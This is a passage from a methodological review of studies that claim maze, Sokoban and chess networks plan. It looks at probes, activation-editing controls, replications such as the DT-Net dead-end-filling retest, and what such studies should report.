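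The team then switched connection features on or off and checked whether the network's path changed to match the edited maze. They ran 200 examples per connection, using only mazes the network had originally solved. In one example, they switched on a feature in Terry for a connection the maze did not have, and the network's path went through it. In Stan, switching on the connection-specific features worked in 35% of cases.

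The abstract reports that it is easier to activate features than to suppress them, but this finding comes from only one network, Terry. Every removal in Stan failed for an unrelated reason. Testing a removal required a maze with one more connection than usual, and Stan could not handle texts longer than those it had trained on.

Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction left behaviour unchanged. The paper does not describe editing a random feature as a control. That control matters less when success means a correct path through one particular new opening, but Korznikov and colleagues' results on partly random autoencoders are a reason to run it anyway.

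These edits are good evidence that Terry uses its map, but weaker evidence that it plans. The network outputs its path one cell at a time, so it could go through a new opening just by checking which neighbouring cells are open once it gets there. A stricter test would open a connection far from the start and check whether the first step changes. A change would show that the network used a distant part of the map to choose its immediate move.

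### A goal location without a route

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied where a network is heading. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, with reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

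From activation maps, the team picked 11 of 128 channels in a middle layer that seemed to mark the cheese. They replaced those channels' values with values from a different maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The two cases differ only in the supposed meaning of the edit, so this is the stricter kind of control that the Sokoban edits lacked.

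The team also replaced 11 randomly chosen channels. The table gives the average change in the network's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels respond to where the cheese is, as the team's hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese does not move (0.88 of 1.26), so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than expected and suggest they may have picked channels with a large influence in general.

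They also tried to steer the network by raising a single activation in one of the channels. They compared this with running the unedited network and with moving the real cheese to the target square. The score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path. On 13×13 mazes it was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network has other ways of tracking it. Even a mean of 0.695 per step gives only about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour.

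The researchers claim to have found goals, not plans, and their behavioural data suggest that the network relies partly on simple cues. For each of 13 networks, trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes, the team fitted a model to predict whether the network reaches the cheese. A longer path to the cheese lowered the odds in all 13 networks, and a greater straight-line distance from the decision square lowered them in nine. Straight-line distance is irrelevant to a planner that knows the path length, so its influence is a sign of a heuristic, though the effect was small in the main network. The rest of the study, including the search for the channels, covers only one network.

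### A shortcut around the planning step

A network trained to predict the next token sees the correct path so far at every step of training, which is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small planning task that should be easy to learn, but the transformer and Mamba architectures both failed to learn it this way. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, describe the cause as a "Clever Hans" shortcut, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

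An example shows how such a shortcut can work. Suppose that five corridors lead away from the start, only one of them reaches the target, and the path is ten steps long. Only the first step requires tracing a corridor to its end. For every later step, the network can look at the cell it has just been given and continue to the next one. A network that guessed the first step and then followed the corridor would get

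(0.2 + 9) / 10 = 92%

of the steps right during training, yet it would solve only one maze in five on its own.

Such a network would be a useful negative control for maze studies. It does no planning, but a probe might well find a map in it because it needs the connections to follow a corridor. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' networks show a similar gap between choosing a first step and following a path. On 6×6 mazes with forks, the network jirpy got the first step right 86.7% of the time and a random later step, excluding the endpoints, 99.2% of the time. On the mazes without forks, the network hallway got 71.5% and 97.3%. A start in those mazes has at most two open neighbours, so guessing between them is right at least half the time. If 43% of the starts were dead ends, guessing would match hallway's 71.5%.

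Nolte and colleagues tested whether a different training objective removes the problem. They trained transformers of about eight million parameters on 100,000 mazes. Some learned by next-token prediction, and others trained with random parts of the text hidden, so they also had to predict cells several steps away.

| Maze size | Next-token training | Hidden-parts training |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
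| 10×10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30×30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

Nolte and colleagues tuned the next-token baseline's learning rate and gave it the architecture that suited it best. This is fair to the baseline, but it means the two columns of results differ in architecture as well as objective. They cite Ivanitskiy's decoded maps and the shortcut result as signs that transformers can represent a maze and still struggle to plan through it. Probing their own next-token network for walls would test this most directly. If the probes could decode the walls accurately from a network that solves a fifth of its mazes, a decoded map would be weak evidence of planning.

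### A learned algorithm, retested

The largest claim about maze networks is that some learned a general algorithm. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly and output the whole solution as an image. The training mazes were 9×9 pixels, which is only 5×5 cells because walls also take up pixels. On 13×13 mazes, recurrent networks 44 layers deep solved 29.7%, against 22.5% for feed-forward networks of the same depth, averaged over several training runs. Deeper recurrent networks solved about half, and more than 70% when run for five extra iterations.

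In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) redesigned the network to receive the maze again at every iteration and trained it to improve partial solutions. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes then solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average and 74% of 201×201 mazes. Networks without the repeated input failed on the 59×59 mazes. The team wrote that their network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

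The larger test mazes differed from the training mazes only in size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed properties other than size. They used newly generated mazes to test the best published network from Bansal's team, which they call DT-Net, and a related network by Anil and colleagues, PI-Net.

| Property of DT-Net | Original study | Retest |
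|---|---|---|
| Solves larger mazes | 97% at 59×59 | all 100 mazes at every size up to 99×99 |
| Solves mazes whose start has several open neighbours | not tested | 72% at 9×9, down from 100% |
| Solves mazes with loops | not tested | accuracy falls steeply, and iterations beyond 30 do not help |
| Settles into a fixed state | reported | mostly alternates between two states, and still solves the maze |

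The claim about size held up well. At each size, 100 successes out of 100 give a lower bound of 97% on the success rate. Knutson and colleagues also trained their own DT-Net on 9×9 mazes without loops, and it also solved larger mazes perfectly, so the result does not depend on the published weights.

The failures suggest that DT-Net had learned dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly blocks every cell with only one way out, except the start and the target, until no such cell is left. In a maze without loops, only the solution remains. In a maze with loops, the loops remain too, because none of their cells is a dead end. DT-Net made the same mistake. Its output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including mazes where both were wrong. The shared errors are much better evidence of this than the shared successes, since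 every correct solver gives the same answer on a maze with one solution.

Neither network matches dead-end filling completely. Dead-end filling works when the start has several open neighbours, but DT-Net often fails on these mazes. All the training mazes started at a dead end, so the network may have come to rely on that. PI-Net often gave similar pictures with parts of the path missing, so it agreed exactly with dead-end filling much less often than DT-Net did.

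Dead-end filling deletes cells by a local rule until only the solution is left, without ever proposing a route or comparing two routes. If DT-Net works this way, it does not plan. Yet it solves mazes far larger than any it trained on, and it solves more of them when it runs for longer. Guez and colleagues took both generalization and a benefit from extra thinking time as signs of planning in DRC. DT-Net may therefore be the closest thing to a real negative control for those two signs, and it shows both. Dead-end filling is also a concrete example of the slow local rule that the corridor experiment on the Sokoban agent could not exclude, because a long dead end takes more iterations to fill than a short one.

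Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a small chance of opening, and used a 30-layer feed-forward network as a baseline. Raising that chance from 0 to 1% greatly improved DT-Net's accuracy across the test mazes. They call this a tiny amount of variety, but these mazes are laid out on a 5×5 grid with 16 removable walls, so about 15% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁶) would contain a loop. The networks trained on more varied mazes were worse at extrapolating to larger ones, and the team could not match these networks to any known algorithm.

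The retest also has a selection problem, because the team tried many settings and kept the best network of each type as a representative example. Each point in their plots is a single trained network. The steep improvement at 1% appears in one DT-Net, so it would be worth repeating with several seeds. The 98.8% match also comes from one published network.

Neither of the original teams appears to have published a reply. Later work on these networks has mostly pursued better extrapolation. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) train them against a second network that learns to tell their outputs from correct solutions, and report more stable results on mazes. They measure a maze's difficulty by the length of its shortest solution, and the original claim held up for that kind of difficulty.

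### Controls in newer maze work

Some recent studies separate reading a maze from planning in it. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested AI models on pictures of 110 mazes, then gave some of the models the correct maze as a text grid instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 6% to 80%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%, so their failures on the pictures came mostly from misreading the maze. The strongest models translated the picture into a grid and searched it step by step in written text. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the 100 core mazes this way, but at its medium setting it solved only four of the ten hardest, where the search no longer fit within its token limit. Because this search happens in text, researchers can read it directly instead of inferring it from activations.

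*Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested a video-generating model on mazes designed to expose shortcuts, prompting it to show a character walking through each one. In "decoy" mazes, the goal is right next to the character but blocked, and the open path around is short enough for the model to manage. The model still moved the character toward the blocked goal. In "detour" mazes, the difficulty is the length of the path, and no attempt succeeded when the detour was 12 moves long. Together, the two kinds of maze can distinguish a heuristic that heads for the goal, which fails on decoys however short the detour, from a planner with a limited range, which fails only on long detours. Even on the easiest mazes, 40% of the random seeds failed. These seeds varied the videos generated by one trained model, not the training of the network.

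Good behaviour in ordinary mazes is not enough to make this distinction. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) makes a similar point about maps. Its agents learned to navigate random 10×10 mazes, finding efficient routes and reusing them. The researchers did not take this as proof that the networks encode direction or distance, and analysed the networks' internal states as well.

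There is also a positive control for maze planning. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers on the individual steps of planning procedures, including a depth-first search of mazes, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up to the last fork. An external memory stores the record of the search, and the transformer sees only the part it needs for the current step. A probe on its activations might therefore miss most of the plan, so the control would suit behavioural tests better than probes.

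## What a study must report for others to check it

Knutson and colleagues could retest the maze claim because Bansal's team had published its trained network and a short program can check any solution. Most other planning claims are harder to check. The table compares the main studies on the details a checker would want. "No" means the study reports none, and a dash means the item does not apply or is unclear.

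| Study | Untrained copy | Raw input | Non-planning network | Random edits | Networks | Probe fits | Test positions | Released | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | – | – | LSTM, status unknown | – | 5 | – | unseen and harder levels | levels | FAR.AI, Chung |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | no | no | ResNet, passed | no | 5, one probed | – | benchmark levels | weights, code | own team |
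| Bush and colleagues | no | yes | ResNet, passed | 5 vectors | 1 | 5 | random levels, handmade levels | no link in main text | FAR.AI, AI agents |
| Path-channels study | – | yes | no | 37 channels | 1, four more in part | – | benchmark and handmade levels | weights | none |
| Jenner and colleagues | yes | no | small network, as filter only | squares, heads | 1 | 5 | filtered puzzles | weights, code | Cruz, Sandmann |
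| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | no | – | weaker solvers | – | best of a sweep | – | generated mazes | – | Spies, in part |
| Spies and colleagues | – | – | no | no | best two of a sweep | – | mazes already solved | – | none |
| Mini and colleagues | – | – | no | 11 channels | 1 edited | – | generated mazes | – | none |
| Bansal and colleagues | – | – | no | – | several | – | larger mazes | weights | Knutson |

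### Where the gaps cluster

No study in the table ran its tests on a capable network known to be unable to plan. The closest is the copy-model agent of Weber and colleagues, but that was a control for an agent that plans by design.

Jenner's team probed an untrained copy of the chess network but not the raw board, while Bush's team probed the raw Sokoban board but not an untrained network. Neither baseline requires training a network, so this gap would be the easiest to close.

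Researchers who measured only behaviour usually trained several networks, while those who examined the networks' internals usually studied one. The FAR.AI team had five trained networks of each kind but probed only one of each in its 2024 paper.

The clearest results from editing activations come from the most selected positions. An experimenter who wants to make an agent take the longer route needs a level with two good routes, and few ordinary levels have them. This selection is reasonable, but it means nobody can tell from the results how often the effect occurs in normal play.

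Releasing weights and code seems to lead others to repeat the work. Two outside teams reanalysed Leela within about a year of the 2024 paper, and both built on the paper's released code.

### How independent each repeat was

New tests on the same weights can catch a mistake in the original analysis, but they can't show whether the result depended on a lucky training run. Training new seeds with the original code tests for that, but would repeat any bug in the code. Rewriting the code from scratch can expose bugs, as well as settings the original paper left out. A new team may not share the original team's assumptions about what to look for. Moving to a new domain tests whether the finding depends on the original game.

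Later steps don't always include the earlier ones, because an outside team can reuse old weights and the original team can change the game. The next table therefore records each step separately.

| Repeat | Network | Code | Team | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's retraining of DRC | new | new | new | same |
| DRC baseline in *Thinker* | new | – | new | same |
| FAR.AI's probes, against Bush's | new | new, similar probe design | one shared author | same |
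| Path-channels study | same, plus four seeds | same training code | same | same |
| Du and Chung's AI agents | already trained | new analysis | AI agents, one shared author | same |
| Bush's Mini PacMan test | new | same method | same | new game |
| Cruz | same | mostly reused | new | same, more puzzle types |
| Sandmann and colleagues | same training run | built on the released code | new | same, puzzles Leela fails |
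| Lin and colleagues | another Leela network | new method | new | same, one known position |
| Knutson's maze retest | published and new | – | new | new kinds of maze |
| Spies and colleagues | new | new method | shared author | same |

FAR.AI, a separate team, trained a new network with different code, but this retraining confirmed only behavioural results (the learning curves and the gain from thinking time). The best replication of a claim about the inside of a network is the agreement between Bush's probes and FAR.AI's. No outside team has yet repeated the Sokoban editing experiments on networks it trained itself.

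The repeat analyses of the chess network have new authors but use the same trained weights as the original. Cruz also thanks Jenner for discussions, which is normal and probably improved the work, but it makes the second analysis a little less independent than the author list suggests. Work on other designs, such as the looped transformer of Rusch and colleagues, extends the Sokoban findings but doesn't repeat them, because a failure to find the same result could come from the change of design.

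### Why the same network can give different answers

Reanalysing a network's existing weights is the weakest kind of replication, but it can still fail. Interpretability researchers call the parts of a network that matter for a task a "circuit", and they usually find one by altering parts and measuring the change in output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the measured effect of a single part varies widely from input to input. Fast approximations add more noise, and averaging the noisy scores over a dataset produced very different circuits after small changes to the data or settings. They ask researchers to report measures of stability routinely.

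Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three sources of variation in language models:

- A new batch of data from the same distribution can give a different circuit. They reduced this variation substantially with a better search method.
- Rewording the prompts can also change the circuit. They attribute this to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different templates.
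- A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on average can do very badly on single examples. They consider this mostly harmless, because the extreme scores often come from how the measure is defined.

In the chess results, the choice of puzzles can matter much as rewording does. Leela's attention head L12H12 matters mainly in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Finding no effect in other puzzles would add to what is known about Leela but wouldn't refute the 2024 result. A different result counts against the original only if the repeat used the same type of position.

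Two checks would show how stable the chess finding is. One is to draw many random halves of the puzzles and report how often the same head ranks first. The other is to repeat the patching with each puzzle's second-best altered position instead of the one Jenner's team chose.

### The reporting list

Each item below would have settled a question that the published studies leave open.

- **A definition of planning, and the result that would refute it, fixed before the test.** Bush and colleagues state three conditions and match an experiment to each, which is more than most teams do. For plan evaluation, though, they ask only for evidence "such as avoiding or improving bad plans". They don't give a number of levels, or a rate, that would have counted as failure, so a handful of revised plans is enough to pass. A sharper version would name a set of levels with a blocked first route and the share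 in which the decoded plan must change to a workable one.

- **Controls and tuning rules, named in advance.** An experimenter who tries several edit strengths and reports the best one gets a score that is too high. Suppose that five strengths all truly succeed half the time, and that the experimenter tests each on 200 fresh levels. The best of the five will score about 4 points too high on average. FAR.AI searched for the best strength for each probe, and with thousands of test moments the inflation there is probably small. Sandmann's team chose the strength on half of the puzzles, scored it on the other half, and repeated this over 200 random splits. They also put 50 random vectors through the same procedure, so the control had the same chance to benefit from tuning.

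- **Every trained network, and not just the best one.** For its learning curves, FAR.AI plotted the median of five seeds with the full range from worst to best, which is a good model to copy for probe scores and edits. The team was equally open about how DRC(3,3) did on puzzles by human designers. It listed all 23 collections, including six in which the network solved nothing.

- **A baseline beside every probe score, and the formula for the score.** FAR.AI trained a probe to detect whether the agent was pacing. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, and a probe that always answers "yes" gets 12.8%, so the team concluded that the network probably doesn't represent pacing. Readers can disagree with that, because they have both numbers. The same paper gives 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions with no such baseline. FAR.AI also computed F1 by pooling the yes-or-no decisions for all the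 classes, while Bush's team averaged the classes equally. If FAR.AI's pool included the class for squares the agent never visits, the pooled F1 would equal plain accuracy, and always answering "never" might beat 72.3%. The team probably left that class out, but the paper's description doesn't settle it.

- **The unit of sample size.** "One network, 25 level designs, eight orientations each" is more informative than "200 levels". The problem grows when researchers split their data. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square and generally analysed only groups of at least 50. Of the roughly 2,200 seven-move puzzles, at most 44 groups could be that large, while the notation allows 877 patterns (the rules of chess exclude some). An average over 50 puzzles is also about 21 times as noisy as one over Jenner's 22,500. Jenner and colleagues add a warning about their own small error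 bars, which is that unknown systematic errors might be much larger.

- **Failed probes and failed interventions.** FAR.AI trained sparse autoencoders on its DRC and reported that their features for the agent's next move scored 5.9 points lower in F1, on average, than single channels of the network. That failure would save another team the effort, and it also points toward the channels, which FAR.AI studied next. Harm done by an edit belongs here too. Sandmann's edit against cautious play also broke 129 puzzles that Leela had solved, which cuts its gain from 519 puzzles to 390.

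- **Parameter counts and hyperparameters, with the code that uses them.** Two networks called DRC(3,3) can have learned under quite different incentives. Bush's agent paid the original 0.01 points per step, a tenth of what FAR.AI's paid, so a typical 30-step solution cost 0.3 points in one case and 3 in the other, against a bonus of 10 for finishing. Nobody should therefore assume that the two agents pace equally often. Printed values can also mislead without the code. FAR.AI averaged its training losses where the original program summed them, and had to divide three settings by 640 to compensate. Someone who copied those values into a program that sums would set all three 640 times too low. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues also mention that early trials with PPO, another common training algorithm, solved far fewer levels. A team that chose PPO and found no planning might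 have learned only that its agent played badly.

- **Checkpoints, including early ones.** Most of the thinking-time gain in FAR.AI's agent appeared in the first 3.5% of its training, and another team that had only the final weights would have to retrain the network to study how. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since one copy of the 1.29-million-parameter DRC takes about 5 megabytes and a hundred copies take half a gigabyte. A release should also state a licence. Jenner's team could find none for Leela's weights, although Leela's code and training data have them.

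Most of this takes only time and some embarrassment to report. FAR.AI disclosed that a rounding mistake made its runs 2,944,000 steps too long. The mistake doesn't change the results, but anyone trying to match the runs exactly will need to know about it.

### What to do first on a small budget

Training takes the most compute. FAR.AI trained 15 networks for two billion steps each, then 12 more for 800 million each to study pacing, nearly 40 billion steps in total. At the speed reported for the *Thinker* experiments, one two-billion-step run would take 80 days on one workstation. FAR.AI wrote a faster simulator, so its own runs probably took much less time, but few groups could repeat the whole programme.

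A group with one graphics card should start with the released networks. It could probe 20 untrained copies of DRC and of Leela, and repeat the edits with at least 20 random vectors and with learned vectors that point the wrong way. All of Jenner's experiments took about a day on a fast data-centre card, so these additions should take days. The group could then run the editing tests on FAR.AI's other DRC seeds, which would raise the number of networks on which the causal claim has been tested from two to six without any new training.

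The missing negative control would take the least compute to build in mazes, where a network trains in a few hours. Researchers could train ten networks to copy dead-end filling and ten more to copy a program that compares routes, then run the usual probes and edits on all twenty. Because they would know which procedure they had trained each network to copy, they could estimate how often a non-planner passes. They would still have to check on unfamiliar mazes that each network follows its procedure, since a network can match a program's answers by other means. If a test failed to separate the two groups in mazes, it would need fixing before anyone spent money on running it in Sokoban.

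New Sokoban runs should come after that, and they can be short. Training five DRC networks for 100 million steps each would take 500 million steps in total, which is a quarter of one FAR.AI run, or about 20 days at the *Thinker* speed. If FAR.AI's curve is typical, 100 million steps is enough for the thinking-time gain to appear. The networks would be weaker players than the published ones, so a negative result would leave open whether planning appears later. Five positive results would be the first evidence from a single planned experiment that the probe results, the edit results and the thinking-time gain appear together in more than half of training runs.
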